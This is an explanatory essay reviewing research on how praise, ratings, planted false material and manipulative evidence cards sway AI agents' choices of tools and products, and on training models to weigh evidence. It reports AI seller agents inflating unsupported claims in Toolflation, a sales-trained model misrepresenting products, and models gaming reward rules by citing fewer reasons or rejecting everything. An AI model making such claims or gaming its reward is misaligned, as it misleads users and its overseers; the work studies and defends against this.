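AI agents often call tools that other companies provide, such as a weather service or an email sender. They find these tools in registries, public directories where each provider writes its own listing. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) tested whether praise in a listing changes which tool an agent calls.

In each trial, an agent received one request and two tool listings, and had to call exactly one of the tools. Wang built both listings from the same description of what the tool does, then added to one of them either a checkable specification, such as "Forecast grid resolution 9 km", or praise with no checkable content. A script confirmed that the praise contained no numbers, units or words about what the tool could do, and neutral filler kept the two listings about equally long. Wang ran every trial with the listings in both orders.

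Wang fixed the hypotheses, listings and analysis before collecting the main data, and set aside three of the 14 kinds of task until the analysis was final. The plan is in Wang's own repository, not an independent registry. Wang amended it before the main runs, partly to make two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, the main subjects. Wang calls the results provisional because two people had not finished checking the praise for hidden factual claims.

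| Praise added to one listing | Change in nano's picks | Change in mini's picks |
|---|---|---|
| Superlative ("A world-class weather forecast tool") | +31 points | +39 points |
| Popular with developers | +18 points | +16 points |
| Vouched for by experts | +7 points | +24 points |
| Will delight your users | +6 points | +4 points |
| All four, "stacked" | +44 points | +43 points |

Stacked praise raised the tool's share from 53% to 96% for nano and from 47% to 90% for mini. On the three kinds of task Wang had set aside, it still added 35 points for nano and 31 for mini. No single kind of praise had a significant effect on those tasks, but that part of the study could not reliably detect effects smaller than 16 to 26 points.

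A checkable specification did no better than one superlative. The difference was −3.2 points for nano (95% confidence interval −9.1 to +2.7) and +0.4 for mini (−10.6 to +10.8). Grid resolution may not matter to someone who wants tomorrow's forecast, so an agent could reasonably give it little weight. But if agents generally reward "world-class" as much as a checkable figure, providers have little reason to publish the figure.

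Picking the praised tool did not necessarily harm the user in these trials, because the tools were otherwise equivalent. When tools don't differ in quality, an agent has to choose on some other basis. When the two listings were identical, both models picked the first one about 72 percentage points more often than the second.

### When praise beats fitness for the task

Wang also put the praise on a tool that was worse for the job. Neither model ever picked a tool that didn't cover the region or language the request needed, however much praise it had. If the tool's numerical limit was too low for the request, praise often got it picked anyway.

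| The request | Weaker tool's limit | Capable tool's limit | Nano picks the weaker tool without praise | With stacked praise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handle a 300 MB file | 5 MB | 2 GB | 50% | 80% |
| Find 15 sources | 5 results | 20 results | 8% | 68% |
| Run code for 5 minutes | 10 seconds | 30 minutes | 8% | 50% |
| Book a meeting for 40 people | 5 people | 100 people | 5% | 35% |
| Email 120 people | 3 recipients | 500 recipients | 0% | 20% |
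| Analyse 250,000 rows | 1,000 rows | 10 million rows | 3% | 13% |

Mini made this mistake only in the search for sources, where praise raised its wrong picks from 0% to 43%. Wang separated the two kinds of limit after seeing the data, so the pattern needs testing on new data. Still, it suggests that praise has the most influence when the comparison takes some work, such as converting megabytes to gigabytes. Judging whether a customer survey supports a claim takes more work than converting units.

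An earlier, exploratory experiment by Wang covered more models. A sales-heavy description beat a neutral one in 95% of trials with DeepSeek-V3, 92% with o4-mini and 68% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. This comparison was confounded, because the sales text was also longer and included words about ability such as "fastest". When Wang tested each kind of praise separately, none moved Claude's choices by more than 3 points. Adding invented statistics and endorsements to plain praise lowered the average result by only 2 points. The models may have given the numbers no credit, or praise alone may have left little room for improvement, since GPT-5.4-mini already chose the praised tool 96% of the time.

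### Comparison articles and shop pages

People who ask an assistant for the best magnesium supplement often get an answer based on comparison articles from the web. *LLMs Struggle to Rank Products Robustly* (Alhamoud, 2026) presented FramingBench, which tests whether the way such an article is written changes how models rank the products. It applies 19 techniques from research on advertising and communication to articles in 10 consumer domains, leaving the product specifications unchanged. All seven models, including GPT-5.4, changed their rankings. The strongest technique put a chosen product first in 76% of cases. How impressive this is depends on the number and quality of its rivals. If there were five equally good products, chance would put a given one first 20% of the time.

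Shop pages add ratings, prices and short promotional lines. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, built ABxLab, which alters a web page before an agent sees it. They showed pairs of similar products in a simulated shop to 17 models from 2024 and 2025, and asked each model to put the better product in the cart. In some trials they added a line under one product's title, such as "This product is a best seller!" Thirty people each made 50 choices from the same pairs. The table shows, in percentage points, how much each feature raised a product's chance of being chosen by the people and by three of the models.

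| Feature | People | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher customer rating | 5.0 | 61.8 | 46.7 | 81.2 |
| Lower price | 9.4 | 24.5 | 32.5 | 12.4 |
| Promotional line | 9.9 | 13.4 | 37.2 | 8.5 |
| Promotional line, when ratings and prices were equal | not tested | 53.3 | 55.9 | 38.5 |

Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are more easily swayed than people on every feature, but their figures support this mainly for ratings. In the trials that people also completed, nine of the 17 models responded less to the promotional lines than the people did. The lines had much larger effects when the products did not otherwise differ, but nobody tested people under those conditions. Some of the lines also gave real information, so an agent that prefers "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" is responding to a lower price.

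The models' reliance on ratings is a more serious problem for appraisal. Ratings come from customers who chose to buy the product and then chose to review it, and Cherep and colleagues cite evidence that ratings often track objective quality poorly. A small difference in rating or price often decided which product the models chose, and a larger difference had little further effect.

Even an unfavourable mention can help a product. *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026) tested five models on choices with one correct answer, then added reviews of features that didn't affect the answer. These more than doubled the probability of picking an inferior product. Moving the review from the best product to an inferior one shifted the choice by about 17 points, while changing it from criticism to praise shifted it by only about 2. If models respond to evidence as they did to these reviews, an article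 criticising the sleep company's survey could make a model more likely to recommend the capsules.

Models also differ widely in how they handle deception. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, planted false material in search results and counted how often agents endorsed the product or service it promoted. Across 13 models, the rate ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. But in a small separate test on installing software, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also rejected a legitimate platform in 8 of 10 cases with no planted material. A buyer who chose a model only for its resistance to deception might get one that discounts legitimate evidence too heavily.

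### Labels, warnings and cleaner text

In Wang's exploratory experiment, a "Sponsored" label reduced picks of the sales-heavy listing by 26 to 34 points in four of five models and hardly affected DeepSeek-V3. Most models still chose that listing most of the time. A warning in the agent's standing instructions that some tools came from commercial partners affected only Claude Sonnet 4.6, by 12 points. Because a label identifies who paid but not whether the claims are true, it penalises a good sponsored tool as much as a bad one.

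Changing the format worked better. A registry can show a tool's limit in a separate field, such as "Maximum recipients: 500", instead of describing it in a sentence. The table gives the share of trials in which nano picked the capable tool when the limits were numbers.

| How the listing showed the limit | With praise on the weaker tool | Without praise |
|---|---|---|
| In a sentence | 49% | 84% |
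| In a structured field | 75% | 88% |

Fields helped nano mainly by protecting it from the praise. Deleting the praise from ordinary sentences would have helped it almost as much as the whole redesign. For mini, the fields alone made no clear difference, but removing the sales text did. Wang therefore recommends that registries hide sales text while the agents are choosing, show limits as fields, and shuffle the order of listings. Someone would still have to check that the fields were true, which Wang didn't test.

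Results from FramingBench support the same conclusion. *LLMs Struggle to Rank Products Robustly* reports that standard defences against prompt injection (commands hidden in a document) largely failed against persuasive framing, probably because they are designed to detect instructions or strange text, and a slanted article may contain neither. Cleaning the documents before the model reads them worked better, as did having the user state the criteria for the choice.

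Other experiments support stating criteria. Telling ABxLab's agents that the user didn't trust expert recommendations nearly eliminated the effect of promotional lines that cited experts. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports 1,000 paired tests of ten freely available models. Adding a short request for a comparison table stopped the models from recommending a sponsored product in 465 tests and led to a new sponsored recommendation in only 6.

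Both remedies need care when the text describes a study. A program that cleans the sleep company's page might turn "buyers slept 40 minutes longer than non-buyers" into "Extra sleep: 40 minutes", removing the only sign of confounding along with the slant. Useful fields for evidence would record what the product was compared with, who decided which people got it, what the researchers measured, and how many participants finished.

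Criteria can also be too blunt. Cherep and colleagues found that agents followed a stated preference almost regardless of a product's other features. A user who asks for "products backed by randomised trials" might then get a poor product with one small trial instead of a good one with careful observational evidence. Asking the assistant to explain what each benefit was compared with, and to weigh it accordingly, leaves more room for judgement.

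### When sellers adapt

Real sellers rewrite their listings when they see what works, but the researcher wrote the listings in Wang's experiments only once. Wang calculates that in a registry with two tools and an agent like nano, a provider gains by adding praise unless it costs more than 92% of the provider's normal share of traffic. Once both providers add praise, their shares are equal again, and both have borne the cost without gaining traffic.

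In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) let AI agents do the rewriting. They used ten real tools that collect data from Amazon and ten that collect it from Instagram. Each of the 360 questions per platform asked for one fact, such as a product's bestseller rank. Before the market opened, the researchers ran every tool on every product or account, so they knew which tools could answer each question.

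An AI seller for each tool then rewrote the tool's description over 19 rounds. The seller saw a real example of its tool's output, its rivals' descriptions and how often buyers had picked each tool. Its only goal was to get its tool picked more often, and its instructions didn't mention honesty or exaggeration. AI buyers chose tools based only on the descriptions.

Sellers running on all five models claimed more and more. Tang and colleagues counted a claim as unsupported if it promised a kind of data missing from the example the seller had seen. The vendors' original Amazon descriptions averaged about 0.5 unsupported claims. In the final round, descriptions by Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 4.7, while those by Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged at most 0.8.

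The buyers got an answer to 89% of their Amazon questions with the vendors' own descriptions and about 30% with Gemini's, compared with 28% if they had chosen at random. The sellers had copied one another until the descriptions were nearly alike, and the buyers picked whichever tool came first in 61% to 79% of cases. On Instagram, the success rate fell from 77% to 40%.

Suppose nine in ten tools that can supply product ratings advertise them, and one in ten tools that can't supply them also do. The claim then has a Bayes factor of 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, so it multiplies the odds that a tool can supply ratings by nine. If every tool advertises ratings, the Bayes factor falls to 1, and the claim doesn't help the buyer tell which tools can supply them, however carefully the buyer reads it.

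But trusting the sellers had worked well until then. Under the other four models, buyers' success never ended more than seven points below where it began, and in 11 of 16 markets it ended higher. Longer lists of mostly accurate claims helped buyers find the right tool, a benefit they would have lost if they had distrusted every description.

Gemini's sellers exaggerated much less when their instructions included a sentence asking them to claim only what their tools returned. But vendors write their own agents' instructions and may leave that sentence out, so Tang and colleagues suggest that the platform publish a record of what each tool has returned. Supplements have no such record, and the nearest equivalent is a trial registry that includes results.

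Training can also push a model towards false claims. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models on the sales pitches that simulated customers preferred. One trained model described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. With one training method, the share of Llama-3.1-8B's pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, a relative increase of 14% but only about three more pitches per thousand.

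El and Zou's summary reports this 14% rise in misrepresentation alongside a 6.3% gain in sales, but their detailed results show that the two figures come from different training methods. The method that raised misrepresentation by 14% gained 5.9 points in head-to-head comparisons, and the one that gained 6.3 points raised misrepresentation by 5.7%. For the other model, Qwen3-8B, one method raised misrepresentation by more than half while sales hardly changed. The link between selling better and lying more is therefore weaker than the summary suggests. Llama did become more persuasive, since real people preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons.

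### The missing experiment

Most of these studies test rhetoric by varying praise, position, ratings or false claims. None of them shows a shopping agent the same product with stronger cited research in one case and weaker cited research in another.

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, came close. They gave six models a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a number. In one example, the general view was that a company kept about 82% of its customers, but an analyst put the figure at 49%, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.97% to 49.03%. For the 2,400 customers in the analysis, the interval should have been about 4 points wide, not 0.06. Pradhan and Goley measured how far each model moved towards the analyst:

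influence = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (analyst's figure − average of the other sources)

If a model answered 60%, the analyst's influence would be (60 − 82) / (49 − 82) = 0.67. Across three subjects, the average influence on Claude Opus 4.5 was 0.67 when the statistics were impossible and 0.68 when they were valid. Yet when the models reviewed only the customer claim, all six identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time. This is a clear gap between recognising an error and taking it into account, although the models also criticised every valid claim in that review.

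Pradhan and Goley then listed the exact statistical checks in the instructions. They conclude that no warning made the models selective, but this seems too strong. For Claude Opus 4.5, the checklist cut the influence of impossible statistics to 0.28 and that of valid ones only to 0.50. For GPT-5.4, the influence of impossible statistics fell from 0.48 to 0.26 and that of valid ones from 0.58 to 0.54. Both models discounted the valid statistics too much, but they discounted the impossible ones more. The checklist failed with two open models, which gave both kinds of statistics more weight than before.

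A study can be confounded even when its numbers contain no flaw such as an impossible interval. In *Confident but Conflicted*, Qi and Lerman (2026) did vary the research itself. They challenged four models' views on 12 health claims with evidence that ranged from a small pilot study to a multi-site randomised trial. The stated sources ranged from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization. When the evidence was weak, the models changed their views more if the source was more authoritative. But the main measure divides each change of view by the authority and evidence scores multiplied together, so its averages can't show whether a trial persuaded a model more than a pilot did. The models also stated how far they agreed with a claim rather than choosing a product.

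The missing experiment would add a third page, with a surrogate result, to the earlier two-page test, in which only the study behind the sleep company's claim changes. It could also vary the price to measure how much weight an assistant gives each study. For the user who would pay $60 for a month of capsules certain to work, the highest price worth paying is $60 times the probability that they work. The table uses the probabilities from the earlier examples and assumes a 50% chance that more stillness means better sleep.

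| Evidence on the page | Probability that the capsules work | Highest price worth paying |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | $12 |
| Survey of buyers and non-buyers | 0.23 | $14 |
| Sound trial that measured stillness with a wristband | 0.40 | $24 |
| Sound trial that measured sleep, with no other trials | 0.80 | $48 |

A researcher would raise the price in steps and record the price at which the assistant stops recommending the capsules. An assistant that stops near $40 on every page is ignoring the studies, while one that stops near $12 on every page is discounting the trials too heavily. Because the probabilities are rough, the order of the four prices and the gaps between them matter more than the exact amounts.

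The researcher would then add stacked praise to each page. If praise raised the survey page's price from $14 to $30, that would be a larger increase than the one from replacing the survey with the wristband trial. The set should also include a page for a product with a well-established surrogate, such as a trial showing lower blood pressure. With the 0.72 probability from the earlier example, that page would justify a price of $43, and an assistant that rejected every surrogate would stop at a much lower price.

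## Two training experiments: resisting manipulated evidence and weighing data

Warnings and cleaner page layouts can reduce the effect of sales text, but several warnings also made models discount sound evidence. A developer who controls the model can also train it on the judgement it should make. Two experiments from autumn 2026 trained models on skills close to evidence appraisal. In one, models learned to pick the right product or investment despite manipulative material mixed in with the facts. In the other, they learned to use the results of related experiments to estimate how likely a biological hypothesis was to be true.

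Both experiments relied mainly on reinforcement learning. The trainer gives the model a question, samples several answers, scores each one, and adjusts the model to make the high-scoring answers more likely. The trainer doesn't have to write perfect answers but does need a good scoring rule, because the model will learn whatever raises its score.

Suppose a model gives four answers to a shopping question, and they score 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1. The average is 0 and the standard deviation is about 0.79. A common method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) subtracts the average from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation, which gives 1.26, 0.63, −0.63 and −1.26. The model becomes more likely to give the first two answers and less likely to give the others. If all four answers score the same, the model learns nothing from the question.

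### Facts and pitches in one pile

In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained three small models to act for a user when dealing with parties whose interests differ from the user's. Much of their work concerns keeping the user's secrets, such as the highest rent the user would pay. The other part, 3,598 examples of manipulated evidence, bears on sellers' claims.

Each of these examples starts with a user's request, some firm requirements and three options. In one, an office needs envelopes for a folding machine, and they must be a standard size, with no tinted window and no self-sealing flap. A language model then writes two to five "clean" cards of evidence, and the right option follows from the requirements and these cards alone. Two models work out the answer independently, and the researchers keep the example only if both agree.

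Next, the language model writes two to five manipulated cards, each using a particular tactic to argue for a wrong option. For the envelopes, these cards mention a restocking delay, claim that a rival works better in the machine, and report that other buyers prefer it. The researchers remove the labels and shuffle all the cards together. The model in training must then choose an option and give one to four reasons, each citing a card.

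Some of the 75 tactics resemble the earlier cases. These include selected past returns for an investment fund, selected results for a training course, and misquoted studies in health information. Others are cruder, such as fake reviews and countdowns.

Sometimes the correct decision is to buy, as in an insurance example where the quoted policy meets all four of the user's requirements. The manipulated cards use a cashback offer, a frightening appeal and an invented discount to push for a needless round of checks. Many of the financial tactics also come in versions that exaggerate the risk or stress missing information, so a model that learned only to be cautious would often be wrong.

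### What the reward pays for

The reward for each answer is:

R = −1 + (2 − η)D + ηF

D is 1 if the model chose the correct option and 0 if it didn't. F is the share of its stated reasons that the clean cards support, as judged by another language model. A reason that overstates what the cards show gets partial credit. Huang and colleagues set η, the weight on the reasons, to 0.5, so the reward becomes −1 + 1.5D + 0.5F.

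| Answer | D | F | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decision, clean cards support every reason | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct decision, clean cards support no reason | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Wrong decision, clean cards support every reason | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Wrong decision, clean cards support no reason | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The worst correct answer scores a full point more than the best wrong one, so good reasons can't make up for a wrong decision. Among answers that reach the same decision, those with better reasons score higher. This matters because a model that guesses among three options will be right a third of the time.

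The judge checks each reason separately but doesn't check whether the reasons together justify the decision. In the insurance example, a trained model gave only one reason for buying, that the premium was $38 a month. This is true and within the user's budget, but three other requirements also had to be met. A model can also raise F by giving fewer reasons. The trained models averaged 2.3 to 2.9 reasons per answer, compared with 3.4 to 3.7 before training. But giving fewer reasons doesn't explain the whole improvement. Among correct decisions, average F rose from about 0.8 to at least 0.94.

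A model may give a true and relevant reason that played no part in its decision. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) cut off models' written reasoning at successive points and measured how much their answers changed. It concludes that rewarding only correct answers isn't enough to ensure that the written reasoning affects the answer. A trainer could run a similar check on the insurance example by removing the card about the premium and seeing whether the model still buys.

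### Better decisions, with some doubt about why

The table shows the share of correct decisions on the test examples. The prompt in the middle column told the model to think first about what the user wanted, which information was useful evidence, and which might be biased.

| Model | Untrained | With the prompt | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marin-8B | 51.6% | 54.4% | 80.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.6% | 64.1% | 71.3% |
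| Qwen3-4B | 53.7% | 73.2% | 65.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.1% | 82.6% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.9% | 87.4% | – |

Training helped all three small models, but Qwen3-4B did better with the prompt alone. This is probably because two-thirds of its training questions were about keeping secrets. When Huang and colleagues trained it once on the manipulation examples alone, it reached 86.0%, close to the untrained Claude Opus 4.8. It could therefore learn the task but struggled to learn both skills together. Developers who train an assistant to appraise evidence alongside other skills may have the same problem.

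Huang and colleagues also tested whether training in mathematics would help. It raised Qwen3-4B's score on a set of difficult problems from 57.8% to 64.0%, but its share of correct decisions on the manipulation examples fell from 53.7% to 44.8%. Training on school arithmetic problems alone lowered that share slightly, to 51.4%. The reason for the fall is unclear because the maths training differed from the manipulation training in several ways. General ability seems to matter, since the two leading models did well without this training, but a developer can't assume that better reasoning will always improve how a model handles sales material.

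It is also unclear how much the training taught the models to resist manipulation, because the researchers didn't record what each model would have decided from the clean cards alone. If an untrained model could solve only 60% of the problems without any manipulation, most of its errors had another cause, and training may mainly have taught it to match facts to requirements.

In a sample of 100 answers, the trained Marin-8B made 22 wrong decisions, and in 19 of them the clean cards supported the reasons it gave. In one case, a user asked whether the evidence supported a claim that outsiders had influenced a policy decision. The clean cards refuted the claim. The model cited one of them, which stated that the decision had used only authorised evidence, but still answered that the claim was supported.

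Huang and colleagues describe this as a faulty inference from good evidence. But the manipulated cards had supported the same wrong answer, so they may have influenced the model even though it cited a respectable source. Either way, an examiner who checked only the citation would have missed the error.

Marin-8B was right in 87.2% of the shopping cases, where it could usually check a requirement against a specification. It was right in only 69.0% of the cases about news, politics and health, where it had to weigh evidence for a claim. Judging a seller's study is more like the second task.

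### Forecasting a hidden result

In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) trained models directly on weighing evidence. Their benchmark, EDB-Bio, takes a hypothesis that a real experiment has tested and hides the result. The model reads up to 16 results from other experiments and estimates the probability that the hidden result supports the hypothesis. The questions cover how drugs change gene activity in cancer cells, which genes cancer cells need to grow, and which genetic variants are associated with which human traits. Each field has 32,000 training questions and 2,000 test questions.

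One question is whether encorafenib, a melanoma drug, increases the activity of a certain gene in a line of stomach cells. Two of the six results shown are for the same drug and gene in other cells, and activity fell in lung cells but rose by a similar amount in skin cells. In a third result, a different drug had no significant effect on the gene in the stomach cells. The other three results come from unrelated drugs and cells. The gene's activity rose in the hidden experiment, but the six results were not enough to be sure of that, so a good answer would have been a probability well away from 0 and 1.

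A reward that only marks answers right or wrong doesn't encourage such an answer. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out that it gives a model a reason to guess when it is unsure, and describes a method that also rewards the model for stating a suitable level of confidence. Igoe and colleagues rewarded the stated probability itself, using the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Here p is the stated probability, and y is 1 if the hypothesis turns out to be true and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose the evidence justifies a probability of 0.8, as one positive trial did in the earlier Bayes calculation. A model that states 0.8 can expect a better score than one that claims to be certain:

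- Stating 0.8: 0.8 × (0.8 − 1)² + 0.2 × (0.8 − 0)² = 0.032 + 0.128 = 0.16
- Stating 1.0: 0.8 × (1 − 1)² + 0.2 × (1 − 0)² = 0 + 0.20 = 0.20

Being too timid also worsens the score, because stating 0.5 gives a score of 0.25 whatever the outcome. If the model states a probability of p and the evidence justifies q, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The model can't change the second term, and the first is smallest when p equals q. Statisticians call a scoring rule strictly proper if, as here, only the honest probability gives the best expected score.

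### Good rankings, poor probabilities

Igoe and colleagues trained three versions of Qwen3-30B, a freely available model, and called them Ibis0. Two learned by reinforcement, with a reward of 1 − (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is the correct answer. One of these states its probability immediately, and the other reasons first. The third version is a classifier, which outputs a number instead of text. It learned from the correct answers with a different strictly proper scoring rule.

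The ranking score in the table is the chance that a model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen true hypothesis than to a randomly chosen false one.

| Model | Brier score (lower is better) | Ranking score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Always states 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-30B, answers immediately | 0.334 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasons first | 0.297 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 0.74 |
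| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.75 |
| Ibis0, answers immediately | 0.193 | 0.77 |
| Ibis0, reasons first | 0.207 | 0.73 |
| Ibis0, classifier | 0.177 | 0.82 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which now have successors, ranked the hypotheses fairly well. But their probabilities were so far off that a program that always output 0.5 got a better Brier score. All three Ibis0 models did better than that program in every field.

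The comparison is somewhat unfair to the untrained models. Only about 9% of the measurements in the drug data show a significant effect, but Igoe and colleagues chose their questions so that half the hypotheses were true, and they didn't tell the models this in the standard prompt. Evidence that raises a probability from 0.5 to 0.8 would raise a probability of 0.1 to only 0.31. Low probabilities would therefore have been reasonable under the assumption that most drugs don't affect most genes. Telling the models to start from 0.5 improved their probabilities somewhat but made their rankings worse.

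Igoe and colleagues also used known outcomes to fit a simple correction to each model's probabilities. This improved the Brier score of the untrained Qwen3 that answers immediately from 0.334 to 0.232, nearly three-quarters of the way to the trained version's 0.193, and brought Claude Opus 5's score to 0.200. Much of what Ibis0 learned may therefore have been how often hypotheses in this dataset are true. The classifier learned more than that, since it was still clearly ahead after every model received the same correction.

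The same thing could happen in training on product claims. If half the products in the training set worked, the assistant might learn to start from a probability of 0.5. Given the survey of sleep capsule buyers, with its Bayes factor of 1.2, it would then put the probability that the capsules work at 0.55 instead of 0.23. It would recommend them to the buyer who needed a probability above 0.42, based on almost no evidence.

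### How far each result moves the model

A model can reach a good final probability while weighing individual results poorly, so Igoe and colleagues also revealed the results one at a time. They compared each change in a model's odds with the change the outcomes justified, and summarised the comparison as a slope. A slope of 1 means the changes are the right size on average, and a slope below 1 means the model overreacts.

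The untrained Qwen3 that answers immediately had a slope of 0.13. When it multiplied its odds by 16, the outcomes justified multiplying them by only about 1.4. After training, its slope was 0.89, the closest to 1 of any model, which is encouraging for training proportionate discounting. Random variation in the written probabilities pulls the slope down, so it may explain some of the apparent overreaction. But the classifier has no such variation, and its slope was only 0.41 even though it had the best Brier score.

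The classifier could also answer some of the questions correctly without any evidence. On the questions about genetic variants, it gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.73 before it received any results, and all sixteen results raised that by only 0.05. On the questions about which genes cancer cells need, the average started near 0.5 and rose by 0.18. The classifier's strong score on genetic variants therefore comes more from prior knowledge than from the evidence. A trainer can detect this in a product-appraisal model by asking for a probability before showing it the seller's page.

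In another test, models chose which hidden result to see next, much as an assistant might choose which file to request from a seller. Asked directly, Ibis0 chose no better than the other models. Igoe and colleagues then had a program use the classifier's probabilities to calculate how much each result was expected to reduce the uncertainty. The program's first choice yielded about 2.5 times as much information as the first choice of the best model asked directly, although it had no clear advantage on the drug data. Training had improved the probabilities, but the model needed a separate calculation to choose well.

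### What carried over to a new field

Igoe and colleagues checked whether the skill transfers by training the classifier on two fields and testing it on the third. They split the improvement in its Brier score into calibration (how well its probabilities match the actual frequencies) and separation (how well it distinguishes true hypotheses from false ones). The last two columns show how much of the improvement from training on all three fields remained when the test field was left out of training.

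| Field left out of training | Brier score, untrained | Trained on the other two | Trained on all three | Calibration gain kept | Separation gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug effects | 0.363 | 0.254 | 0.206 | 86% | 10% |
| Genes needed for growth | 0.286 | 0.234 | 0.171 | 64% | 0% |
| Genetic variants | 0.351 | 0.299 | 0.154 | 58% | −7% |

The classifier kept most of the gain in calibration but almost none of the gain in separation. In two of the three new fields, its Brier score was still worse than 0.25. Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that even the calibration may not be a general skill. Half the hypotheses were true in every field, so a model that had learned only this fact could have applied it in the new fields. The researchers didn't test transfer with the two versions that write their answers.

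An assistant trained on supplement studies might similarly become suitably cautious about software without getting better at telling good software studies from bad ones. There is some reason to hope for more, because noticing that customers chose to buy a product doesn't require the specialist knowledge of genes and drugs needed to separate true from false hypotheses in biology. The same flaw also appears in studies of wellness programmes and online advertising. Whether training on confounding in one market helps in another still needs testing. Huang and colleagues' results can't show this, because their test examples used the same 15 kinds of situation and the same tactics as their training examples.

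### Evidence that is partly right

The ideal model in *Loyal Agents* ignores the manipulated cards because they contain nothing that should affect the decision. Ignoring the evidence would be nearly right for the survey of capsule buyers, but not for the one success picked from five trials, which was still enough to justify buying the capsules.

EDB-Bio rewards a model for giving each result its proper weight, but no seller selected the results. The researchers filled each set by fixed rules, mixing closely related experiments with irrelevant ones. A model could therefore treat the mix of favourable and unfavourable results as roughly representative. On a sales page, the same habit would let cherry-picked results mislead it. Neither experiment trained a model to give reduced weight to a seller's study that has a real flaw but still provides some useful evidence.

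Other work trains causal reasoning or the reading of trials more directly. The CausalFlip paper trains a small model on causal reasoning steps. *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025) uses causal problems to study how far the benefits of reinforcement learning extend, and *Scaling Causal Reasoning with Increasingly Complex Causal Simulators* (2026) uses simulators, which can supply any number of problems with known answers. *AutoForest* (2026) cites work by Pronesti and colleagues that applies reinforcement learning to numerical reasoning about clinical trial papers. That skill is useful for appraisal, but it wouldn't reveal confounding or a cherry-picked subgroup.

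A developer could train a model to weigh sellers' evidence by rewarding it according to how its recommendations turn out. Suppose a product is worth $60 to the user if it works and nothing if it doesn't. The developer shows the model the seller's page and a price drawn at random between $0 and $60, and the model recommends for or against buying. If it recommends buying, its reward is the product's actual value minus the price; otherwise the reward is zero. The best policy is to recommend buying only when the price is below $60 times the probability that the product works, which is the price limit from the proposed shopping test.

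This amounts to using the Brier score. Measure prices and rewards as fractions of $60, and let p be the highest price at which the model still recommends the product. It recommends buying in a share p of cases, at an average price of p/2, so its average reward is:

p × (y − p/2) = ½ × [y − (p − y)²]

The model can't change y, which is 1 if the product works and 0 if it doesn't, so it maximises its reward by minimising (p − y)². The trainer doesn't have to ask for a probability. A model that criticised the survey but still recommended the capsules at $40 would lose reward for the recommendation, however good its criticism was. The method requires products whose true effects the trainer knows.

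### Learning suspicion instead of appraisal

A model can also earn a high reward by rejecting nearly everything. Suppose 80 of 100 training pages describe products that aren't worth buying, and the model gets 1 point for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one. Rejecting every product earns 80 − 20 = 60 points. A model that reads the evidence and decides correctly on 75% of both the good and the bad products earns 75 − 25 = 50, so training would favour the model that rejects everything.

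Making half the products good would remove this advantage. The model that rejects everything would earn 0 points, and the careful one would still earn 50. But a balanced set could teach the model that half of all products work, which is the problem EDB-Bio illustrates. A trainer could avoid both faults by varying the proportion between groups of examples and stating it in the prompt. For instance, a prompt could say that about one in five products of this kind works. The model would then have to use the stated proportion along with the evidence, and no fixed habit of accepting or rejecting would score well across all the groups.

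The model may also learn to recognise the style of bad evidence instead of its flaws. In *Loyal Agents*, one language model wrote all the manipulated cards, following instructions to use particular tactics. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have learned to spot that model's style, and they didn't test manipulation written by another model or tactics absent from training. If a model has learned only the style, a seller could mislead it by describing a confounded survey in dry, journal-style language. The model might also reject a sound trial because a marketing department wrote the summary.

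A simple program given only word counts can show how serious this problem is. If it can tell the clean cards from the manipulated ones, the model in training can probably do so too, without understanding either. The remedy is to vary the praise and the evidence separately, as in the proposed shopping test. Tone would then not predict quality, and the model could raise its reward only by examining how the seller got the result.

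The trainer should also track decisions on sound and flawed pages separately during training. If the model rejects more flawed products but also recommends fewer good ones at the same prices, it is becoming more suspicious without necessarily getting better at appraisal.

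## Building a test of appraisal skill: trial emulations and a school programme in Uganda

A trainer can compare a model's decisions on sound and flawed pages only if someone already knows which are which. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) lists choosing an appropriate reference standard among the familiar questions for any such study. Simulated worlds have exact answers but contain no advertisements, and human reviewers often disagree about a trial's risk of bias. Two older projects suggest other sources of correct answers. One used insurance records to reproduce the results of randomised trials, so each of its studies can be checked against a trial. The other wrote questions to measure how well Ugandan schoolchildren judge claims about treatments.

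### Thirty-two trials, repeated with insurance records

RCT-DUPLICATE is a project based at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, with funding from the FDA. Wang and Schneeweiss report its results for 32 drug trials in *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (2023). They chose trials that insurance records could plausibly imitate, so the 32 aren't typical.

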